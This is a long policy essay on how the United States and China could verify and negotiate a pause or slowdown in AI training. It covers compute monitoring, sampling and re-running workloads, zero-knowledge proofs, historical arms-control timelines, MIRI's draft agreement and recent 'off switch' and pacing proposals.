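Such a limit is cheap, and according to the essay, governments could install it securely within a year. But it would interfere with generating video, and it restricts only how much data moves, not what the data is for. Training methods that need less communication are also improving, and the essay concludes that traffic limits alone might not slow training much. Inspectors therefore need to check the computation too.

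### From recorded traffic to a second run

The main method has six steps:

1. **Record.** Devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves the computers. Where there are no taps, job logs are a weaker substitute.
2. **Commit.** The tap turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the original. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
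3. **Sample.** Inspectors pick some of the records at random. Because they choose after the operator has committed, the operator can't prepare those records specially.
4. **Re-run.** The operator hands over the chosen records, and a separate computer repeats the calculation with the model the operator declared.
5. **Compare.** If the second result differs from the recorded one, the operator has to explain why.
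6. **Account for the rest.** Inspectors estimate how much computing the recorded work required and compare it with what the chips could have done.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the first two steps that covers a whole data center. Taps would be placed on every wire that carries information between the computers and the outside world. An auditor could then demand the data behind any hash, even long afterward.

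An operator that owns the computer used for the second run could rig the result, and inspectors who own it could use it to pass the operator's secrets to a rival. A MIRI working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes guarding against both by cutting the computer off from outside networks, physically monitoring it and repeating the calculation on several different kinds of machine.

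Isolation protects large secrets better than small ones. If shielding held leaks to 1,000 bits a second, copying a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years. But an important idea about how to train models might fit on one page, which would leak in under a minute.

The two runs don't always match even if the operator is honest. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals, which occasionally changes a word in the answer. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that prototypes tolerate a mismatch of about 1%, and argues that this tolerance would have to fall below 0.01% for re-running alone to make training impractical. Software that gives exactly repeatable results would remove most of this variation. The AI company Thinking Machines already trains models this way, with a reported slowdown of about 5%.

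Cryptography might make the second run unnecessary. An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK. With FlashProve, a company commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

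These proofs take far more computing than the answers they cover, but proving only a random sample of answers makes this less of a problem. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much computing as the answer. A data center that sets aside 0.1% of its compute could still prove one token in a billion, which at Google's volume is 480,000 tokens a month. *A system overview* lists zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature. The proofs show where an answer came from but not what else the chips were doing, so inspectors would still need the sixth step.

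### How many jobs to check

If a fraction *f* of a data center's jobs is forbidden and inspectors check *n* jobs at random, the chance of catching at least one forbidden job is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

As with the missing racks in a chip count, 300 checks will probably expose a violation rate of 1%, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 95%. Rarer violations need more checks:

| Forbidden share of jobs | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
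|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of jobs that are forbidden and hardly at all on the total number of jobs. Three hundred checks work about as well for a data center with a billion jobs as for one with ten thousand, so a small computer that re-runs a sample of jobs is enough to check a very large site.

Jobs vary enormously in size. A data center might answer a billion prompts and also carry out one forbidden training run, which a random sample of jobs would almost certainly miss. Inspectors should therefore sample chip-hours instead. If the training run uses 10% of the chip-hours, checking 29 of them at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one from that run.

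The formula also assumes that a mismatch always means a violation. If 1% of honest checks fail because of numerical noise, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms at an honest site and about six alarms at a site where 1% of the work is forbidden. Telling the two sites apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take about 1,600 checks. That is still feasible for short pieces of inference, but a false accusation between rival states could end an agreement, so both would probably want a much lower error rate, which would require many more checks.

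### Accounting for every chip-hour

Sampling can test only recorded work. To rule out unrecorded work, inspectors have to show that the recorded jobs used nearly all of the site's computing capacity.

The share of chip-hours that inspectors must account for depends on the size of the site. A run at the draft treaty's limit takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s. Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle supplies that much in about an hour. To rule out one such run in a 30-day month, inspectors there would have to account for 99.86% of the chip-hours.

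At any time, some of a data center's chips are spares or awaiting repair, and inspectors need evidence that these chips are idle. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the data center's power use with what its declared jobs should draw, but they list predicting that figure accurately as an unsolved research problem.

Inspectors can also tell chips to fill their memory with random data and then ask for samples of it, which shows that little room is left for a hidden model. The operator then reloads an approved model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that these wipes would have to cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory and happen every few minutes. In an early engineering test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving storage drives out of the racks would help, but the results would still fall far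 short of those requirements.

The essay also considers a lower standard, under which inspectors would account for more than 95% of the computation. It argues that this would probably slow training with today's methods a great deal. That might be enough if the goal is a slowdown, but it would not enforce the draft treaty's limit, because 5% of a month's computation at New Carlisle is enough for 36 training runs of that size.

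Baker and colleagues also make limited claims about what such checks could catch, considering only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even the smallest of these would exceed the draft treaty's limit several times over. Workload verification is therefore much better suited to a pause that forbids only the largest runs than to one with the treaty's lower limit.

### Inference only, or training too

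Developers of these tools have to decide what to verify first. Inference-only verification aims to show that a data center runs approved models and does nothing else. Training verification would let some training continue and check that it follows rules, such as a limit on operations or a requirement to use only agreed code and data.

The verification supplement to AI 2040 proposes allowing only inference at first and adding verified training later. It would allow only approved models and inference software, remove the fast links between racks, limit the remaining traffic, wipe memory and re-run samples of the computation. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya also recommends that the first demonstration add inference-only checks to existing equipment.

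In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on this approach. She worries that a growing part of the field now favors inference-only work, which could leave governments with nothing else to use. She does not think the approach is useless, nor does she want the field to switch straight to training verification, which is arguably harder.

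That concern is reasonable. Training and inference are hard to separate, since much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model and grading its answers. A government that can verify only inference also has to forbid all training at the sites it monitors, including training for safety research and small medical models. Pressure to reopen those sites to training would grow each month, and officials would have no verified way to do it. Inference-only verification also doesn't prevent an approved model from doing AI research, so the choice of which models to approve matters as much as the checks.

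One argument for checking inference before training is that re-running a short answer takes little compute, while re-running part of a training job requires the model's full state at that moment and a large amount of data. Another is that the field is so small that dividing its staff evenly would delay both projects. A sensible compromise is to install inference checks first but start research on training checks now.

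### Published lead times

Nobody has built a complete system, so published lead times are judgments about work that has barely begun:

| Source | Lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Verification supplement to AI 2040 | One to two years, reportedly | A plan for a verified US–China deal |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | About one year for retrofits; perhaps two for sturdier on-chip functions | One writer's judgment after about a week of research |
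| *Verification for International AI Governance* | A few years | Assumes serious effort and purpose-built devices |
| Experts in the UN board's brief | From two years to never | Expert opinion; the low end assumes tens of millions of dollars |
| Baker and colleagues | A condition instead of a date | Literature review, 18 expert interviews and the researchers' own analysis |

The one-year figure covers measures of very different difficulty. The essay considers it feasible to unplug fast links and limit traffic, and probably feasible to re-run outputs and account for computation or memory, but it doubts that memory wipes are practical. Its author first wrote that none of the three stronger measures was obviously feasible at short notice. After more thought and conversations, the author decided they were feasible and that engineers would probably build prototypes of some within a few months.

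Baker and colleagues are more cautious. In their paper's summary, they warn that operators will probably be able to get around functions in chips and devices attached to them until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. The paper describes six independent layers of verification. The three that could start soonest are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which rely on people and need little new technology. Nobody knows how well these would work against a state that has chosen loyal staff for a secret project.

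### From one rack to the world's data centers

Most of these estimates also combine research, prototypes, hardening against a hostile state and installation, which can take very different amounts of time.

Prototypes exist only on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo combines network taps with DiFR, a method of comparing two runs that allows for numerical noise. It is also working on hashing, power analysis and memory wipes, and wants governments and companies to tell it which claims they most need to verify.

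Much of the remaining engineering has yet to start. Amodo reviewed the status of 17 workstreams needed for the approach in AI 2040 and found only four active, according to a summary by *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates these checks in software. Most of the others had not started or were not on track, including security for the re-run computer, a repeatable way of running models, and new kinds of tap. Cankaya adds that engineers have yet to show that factories can produce secure taps in large numbers, or that light split off from a fiber-optic cable is strong enough to read without amplification.

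Hardening means having skilled attackers try to defeat the system, fixing the weaknesses they find, and repeating. Lucid Computing, a startup, has begun doing this on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. According to Amodo, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is a good arrangement, but the US and Chinese governments would each want to run their own attacks before trusting the equipment.

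Nuclear arms control gives a rough idea of how long that could take. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try out ways of measuring underground explosions at each other's test sites. They had carried out both tests by September 1988, nine months later, and signed new verification rules in June 1990. The process took two and a half years, even though both countries had decades of experience with the technology. Amodo cites this joint experiment as a model for AI.

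Installation time depends on where the taps go. Tapping only a data center's outside connections requires the fewest devices, but tapping every rack reveals more. At 100 H100-equivalents per rack, the 50 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 would fill 500,000 racks. If a team of two technicians can equip four racks a day, 500 teams would need 250 working days, or about a year. By starting with the largest sites, they could cover a large share of the world's compute much sooner.

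The cost of the equipment is unlikely to be the main constraint. In a summary of AI 2040, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. Spread over 500,000 racks, that would be $2,000 to $18,000 per rack, and a rack can cost millions.

The shortage of people is more serious. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended an early workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, on verifying AI treaties. In May 2026, a workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The two workshops covered somewhat different topics, and many attendees probably work on verification only part of the time. The field is tiny compared with the companies whose work it would check.

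With plenty of money and staff, it would probably take two to three years to go from the decision to a working system. Engineers might need 6 to 12 months to get from one rack to a prototype for a whole data center. Hardening the system and getting both governments to accept it would take at least another year. Installation would take about a year, but could partly overlap with the hardening. If both governments accepted weaker checks at first, they could reopen some data centers for inference after about a year.

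AI could speed up the research and programming, but it would do less to speed up factories or build trust between governments. It could also make the checks obsolete sooner. The one-year retrofits depend on training methods staying roughly the same, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that the retrofits might fail if an agreement begins during an intelligence explosion, when AI can quickly invent new methods.

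### Counting compute instead of re-running it

A slowdown might not need this much proof. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company without a limit spends about two-thirds of its compute on capabilities research. With a limit, that share falls to 20%, and just over half of the compute serves customers.

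The scheme works like financial accounting. A company logs every job with its chip-hours, its owner, and the model or data involved. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs, and any job that makes AI more capable counts toward the limit, even if it also improves safety. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

Each report would also describe around 30 projects that the company had classed as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute classed as harmless were mislabeled, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including some of it, but if only 1% were mislabeled, the chance would be 26%. Repeating the sampling every two weeks would raise these chances.

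Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, since a limit would give companies a reason to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. They also want false reports to carry legal penalties. Companies could first put the figures in the safety documents that California's transparency law requires, then move them to financial disclosures, which carry greater liability.

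The basic version needs no new chips or taps, and companies already track who uses their clusters. They could probably publish their first figures within a few months of agreeing on the categories. Defining the categories may be harder than the logging, because capabilities research is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases, as Dean and Larsen concede.

An error of 6% is tolerable for some rules but not others. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%. An auditor could still tell that company apart from one using two-thirds of its compute for that research. But the five leading American developers averaged about 1.2 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025, and 6% of that could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about ten hours.

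## Negotiating the agreement and bringing it into force

The United States and China can't send inspectors into each other's data centers until they have agreed on the terms. The process has three stages: from serious talks to signature, from signature to entry into force, and from entry into force to the first inspection. Six well-known arms control agreements took between three months and 13 years to complete all three.

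### How long past agreements took

The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, while START I and New START limited long-range nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned chemical weapons worldwide. In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The figures in parentheses give the time since the previous step:

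| Agreement | Serious talks begin | Signature | Entry into force | First inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 15 July 1963 | 5 August 1963 (3 weeks) | 10 October 1963 (2 months) | None |
| INF Treaty | March 1985 | 8 December 1987 (33 months) | 1 June 1988 (6 months) | 1 July 1988 (1 month) |
| START I | June 1982 | 31 July 1991 (9 years) | 5 December 1994 (40 months) | March 1995 (3 months) |
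| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1984 | 13 January 1993 (about 9 years) | 29 April 1997 (51 months) | June 1997 (1 month) |
| New START | May 2009 | 8 April 2010 (11 months) | 5 February 2011 (10 months) | April 2011 (2 months) |
| Iran deal | September 2013 | 14 July 2015 (22 months) | 16 January 2016 (6 months) | Inspectors already there |

Nobody signed the Iran deal, so its row gives the dates when negotiators concluded it and when its main limits took effect.

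The durations in the first column depend on a judgment about when negotiations began. The three weeks for the test ban cover only the final talks in Moscow, but the same three governments had been negotiating about nuclear tests since October 1958. The INF talks first opened in November 1981, and the Soviet delegation walked out two years later. Counted from the first meeting, the test ban took almost five years rather than three weeks, and the INF treaty took six years rather than 33 months.

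The last stage looks quick because governments did much of the preparation during the second, between signature and entry into force. The United States set up an inspection agency within two months of signing the INF Treaty, and the future staff of the chemical weapons inspectorate had four years to get ready. An AI agreement that took effect within weeks of signature would leave no time for this preparation, unless somebody had trained the inspectors beforehand.

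### What made them fast or slow

The test ban was negotiated quickly for several reasons. Only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took part. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened all three, and the two Western governments had already proposed a draft partial ban two months before the crisis. The main obstacle was underground testing. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The negotiators resolved this by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, because each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside the country.

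Negotiators could likewise limit an AI agreement to the data centers that satellites can find, which means those above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The drawback is that AI developers would go on training at smaller sites, just as the superpowers went on testing nuclear weapons underground for almost three decades.

The New START negotiators could work from the text of START I, and both countries had almost 15 years of experience with its inspections. START I was due to expire in December 2009, which gave the negotiators a deadline, but they missed it by four months. The Iran deal could rely on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already working in the country. The INF Treaty needed intrusive inspections, but its central rule was simple. It banned a whole class of missiles, so finding a single one after the deadline for eliminating them would prove a violation.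 An emergency shutdown has the same advantage over a cap on training, since any running chip would break the rule.

START I was slow because it limited weapons instead of banning them, and the two sides had to agree on how to count warheads on several kinds of missile and bomber. They also argued for years about American missile defense. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing, and the treaty could not take effect until Ukraine, which had inherited some of the missiles, gave up its claim to nuclear weapons. About 40 countries had to agree by consensus on the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for inspecting private industry, and 65 had to ratify the treaty before it took effect.

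Disputes over verification can also delay an agreement that leaders have already signed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty took effect only in December 1990, more than 16 years later. A joint experiment at each other's test sites in 1988 helped end the delay. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the experiment as a case of technical cooperation between rivals that made arms control easier.

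An AI agreement could start with two governments, as the faster cases did. Otherwise, it would look more like START I, with numerical limits, heavy verification and no earlier treaty to copy. The AI compute it limits would also grow during the talks. At the present rate, the world's stock would increase more than fivefold in the 22 months the Iran deal took to negotiate.

All six agreements in the table succeeded, which makes negotiation look faster than it is. A fairer list would include SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never approved, and START II, which the presidents signed in 1993 but which never entered into force. It would also include the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is still not in force, and the talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons, which collapsed in 2001. For the six successes, the median time from serious talks to the last completed stage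 is just under three years. Adding these four failures, and treating them as never finishing, raises the median to about 13 years. The exact figure depends on which failures are added, but adding any would raise the median.

### Legal shortcuts

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, which can easily take a year. Governments have three ways around that.

One option is an executive agreement, which a president can make alone or with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. President Nixon got Congress's approval for the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers, which took effect just over four months after he signed it. A president acting alone can be faster, but a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether chips in a private data center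 count as armaments.

An agreement made without congressional approval is also easy to leave. President Obama treated the Iran deal as a political commitment and never sent it to the Senate as a treaty. President Trump abandoned it in May 2018, less than three years after negotiators concluded it.

Such an agreement also gives officials no new power over private companies, so they have to use existing laws, though these can go quite far. The Trump administration recently pressured Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Letting Chinese officials read a company's code would be a much bigger step, and the company would probably challenge it in court.

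The second shortcut is provisional application, in which countries follow all or part of a treaty before it is legally in force. This let inspectors start work in Syria two weeks before the country's membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. It can also last for decades, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has a working network of about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, even though it has not entered into force.

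The third shortcut is for each government to restrict its own companies under its own laws, without a shared text, and watch whether the other does the same. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Because there was no shared text, there were no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises.

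Two governments could shut down their largest data centers within days by making matching announcements, and satellites could check for heat from the cooling equipment. Matching announcements would be much less useful for a slowdown, because satellites can't tell whether a running data center is serving customers or training a new model. Checking that requires inspectors, who need the other government's written permission.

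Each shortcut mainly saves time after the two sides have settled the terms. To save time before that, they need a draft.

### What MIRI's draft would require

Scher and colleagues published a full draft agreement in November 2025, with commentary on each article. Its governing body, the Executive Council, would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A technical body under a director-general would run the monitoring, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

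The draft sorts new training runs into three bands. Developers could carry out runs below 10²² operations without approval. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, they would have to submit their code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from on-site inspectors from both countries. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Further training of existing models would have a lower cap of 10²³ operations, because many of those models have been copied too widely to withdraw.

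The draft sets itself tight deadlines:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility | 120 days after entry into force |
| Update the register | Every 90 days |
| Announce a planned transfer of chips | 14 days before |
| Open a suspected site to a challenge inspection | 24 hours after the council calls for one |
| Explain a suspected violation | 5 days after another member raises it |
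| Give notice of withdrawal | 12 months before leaving |

The first of these is probably unrealistic. Counting only the large sites would take five to eight months even if officials had all the legal powers they needed, and the draft also covers far smaller ones. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centers within days or weeks, but acknowledge that moving chips could take longer because the receiving sites might need new buildings. Their commentary also offers a more practical alternative, in which governments would deal with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, then move on to smaller sites.

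A more serious flaw is that the council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the team. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on other protections, including whistleblowers and each side's own intelligence services, and ultimately on the right to sabotage or attack a violator's data centers. That last option is close to unusable between two nuclear powers, so a real agreement would be better off with the chemical weapons rule, though an agreement with that rule would probably take longer to negotiate.

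Starting with just the United States and China makes sense if speed matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up, and Washington and Beijing could use that time to bring in everyone else. Taiwan needs its own arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing does not accept it as a state. The draft cites Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

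None of the draft's 15 articles covers signature, ratification or entry into force, so the draft sets no start date for its 120 days. An appendix describes a possible six-stage path, also without dates. In the first stage, the two leaders would issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only in the third stage.

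*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a less demanding treaty, under which development above a compute threshold could continue but would need strict audits of the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Governments could sign this treaty sooner because it wouldn't immediately stop any development. But that would postpone their hardest argument until an auditor tried to halt a leading company's work.

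### Where the United States and China stand

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, but used "AI" instead. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

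This was modest progress. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control. Before the meeting, an analyst quoted by the Washington Examiner expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, which a treaty would need to define.

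On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The next round was to take place around Trump and Xi's meeting at a regional summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

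Even the incident channel was unfinished in mid-November. Neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two countries have started on the second of Scher and colleagues' six stages without finishing the first.

China's public position is less clear. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared it was losing the race. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering", but less than two weeks later China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel.

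Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. In a paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that the other side can check. They sort the methods of checking into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. The paper has no official status, and they acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity. Still, negotiators could use its terms if they needed a shared vocabulary quickly.

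### Whether a shock could create the will

Leicht and Singer, writing before the September summit, saw little chance of a quick agreement. Trump had indicated that he was not interested in slowing AI, Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and Beijing had just rejected the idea. But they thought Beijing's refusal probably had more to do with fear of American containment than with a settled view of AI, and that it could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behavior in their own models. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was similarly cautious, but also advised against counting the two leaders out.

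Negotiators have some signs of agreement to build on. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers increasingly agree about AI's most catastrophic risks even as they split over chips and standards. But much of its evidence is national laws and frameworks, and a government can regulate its own companies for years without letting a rival inspect them.

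The best argument for a faster timetable is that governments have moved quickly after a scare. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and signed the test ban within ten months. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments moved even faster, signing a convention on reporting nuclear accidents that September and bringing it into force in October.

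The accident convention, produced within six months of Chernobyl, only required countries to tell each other about accidents. A convention on the safety of the reactors themselves was not ready for signature until 1994 and did not enter into force until 1996, ten years after the accident. Its rules are weak, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports instead of on inspections. Washington and Beijing have already taken the easy step of agreeing to share information about AI incidents, and the next step would cost their companies a great deal of money.

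A shock could also make an agreement harder to reach. If AI agents from one country damaged the other's power grid, the victim might suspect an attack and speed up its own AI program. The incident channel could let the responsible government explain itself within hours, as long as someone on the other end answers.

### A forecast of about four years

The most explicit forecast of how long an AI agreement would take dates from 2023. Guest's *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* considers a US–China agreement to regulate training runs. It counts from a "risk awareness moment", when enough people are worried about extreme risks from AI to make extreme measures possible. Guest expected a signed agreement to take about four years from then, with a 90% chance that it would take between two and eight.

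The forecast starts from the average length of past negotiations:

| Type of agreement | Average negotiation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet or US–Russian limits on strategic nuclear weapons | 3.4 years | 10% |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 years | 20% |
| IAEA inspection agreements with richer countries | 9.4 years | 20% |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 years | 20% |
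| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 3.2 years | 30% |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, which Guest shortened to four mainly because frightened leaders would negotiate faster. Without the third row, the average of the other four would be 3.3 years. That row is also the least similar case, because it covers countries that had already joined a treaty and were under little pressure to settle the details.

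The four years apply only if the United States and China negotiate seriously, which Guest gave about a 40% chance. That figure assumes widespread alarm in both countries and a strong push by people worried about AI. Guest multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would want the agreement by a 70% chance that talks with China would then get under way. Guest found no good historical data for either number and relied on intuition.

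Guest estimated a 70% chance that, once signed, the agreement would be either fully in force or mostly followed informally within six months. Only about half of the six agreements in the historical table took effect that quickly, but that rate is a slightly low benchmark because Guest's forecast also counts informal compliance. Multiplying the 40% chance of an agreement by 70% gives a 28% chance that, after a risk awareness moment, the two countries reach an agreement and follow it within six months of signing, assuming no AI catastrophe happens first.

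The averages leave out negotiations that failed, although the 40% partly makes up for this. A bigger weakness is that the forecast concerns a formal agreement with far-reaching verification. Guest allowed for less formal versions, at least as a stopgap until a treaty was ready, and those could come much sooner. Guest also thought one worried country might be enough, since it could offer the other something in return for joining. If that country were the United States, it could offer access to chips.

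The historical cases suggest a different time for each grade of pause, counting from the day both leaders want an agreement:

| Grade of pause | Closest precedents | Talks | From agreement to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown of large sites | Announcements of 1991; Limited Test Ban Treaty | Days to 3 months | Days to 2 months |
| Inspected slowdown | New START; Iran deal | 6 months to 2 years | Up to 6 months by executive agreement, about a year by treaty |
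| Verified operation | INF Treaty; limit on underground tests | 2 to 3 years or more | 6 months, or much longer if the two sides don't trust the equipment |

Six months for an inspected slowdown would be faster than either precedent. That estimate assumes a crisis, a draft that both sides' experts already know, and a willingness to start with well-known companies and data centers. Without a crisis, New START's 11 months looks like the minimum, and even that treaty replaced one that had been in force for almost 15 years.

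## Proposals to build now and switch on later

Governments can prepare for a pause before agreeing to one. They can count chips, train inspectors and test verification equipment while AI companies carry on as usual, and decide later whether to use any of it. Several proposals since May 2025 take this approach, but they differ on what the finished system should do and which government should start.

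### What each proposal would build first

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI use "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt AI development on demand. The halt would be a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until researchers have good grounds to think that progress can resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher warn that this might take decades. They distinguish building the off switch from using it, because people who see no need for a halt today might still agree that humanity should be able to stop.

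Anthropic asked for a similar option in June 2026, without favoring a halt. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the company published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote most of its code, and that the world had no tools for slowing this acceleration if it continued. Anthropic also argued that stopping alone would change who led but "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing."

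The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July. It asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It doesn't ask any company to slow down yet, and it doesn't name the tools or say when they should be ready or what should trigger their use.

That vagueness helped the statement attract signatures. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first evening, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The named signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a count in which about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind, had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement,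 though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also helped shape the wording.

Plan A, the strategy in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario, also appeared in July and is much more specific. It combines a US–China deal with a chip registry and technical checks that would allow inference at first and verified training later. Plan A would replace the race with slow, supervised development, whereas MIRI's halt would stop frontier work altogether.

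The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would prototype verification technology, run shared hardware testbeds, offer prizes and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data center. CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for all its work, including the consortium. Of IFP's 23 recommendations, these are the ones that would shorten the lead time for verified operation.

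Under Amodei's plan, AI companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Democratic governments and their companies would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and finally they would try to coordinate with China. In November 2026, Amodei added an outline for a US law that would require evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing. The law would also impose a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future models. As Parekh's *AI* (2026) summarizes it, the outline also includes capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of a model unless safety and security had improved to match.

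| Proposal | In place before a pause | What it would switch on | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's off switch | Monitoring, legal powers and institutions able to restrict dangerous AI worldwide | A halt of unlimited length | Internationally |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tools for slowing the whole field | A slowdown or pause, if needed | With several companies at once |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Unspecified technical and governance tools | A slower pace of automated AI research | With US support for an international effort |
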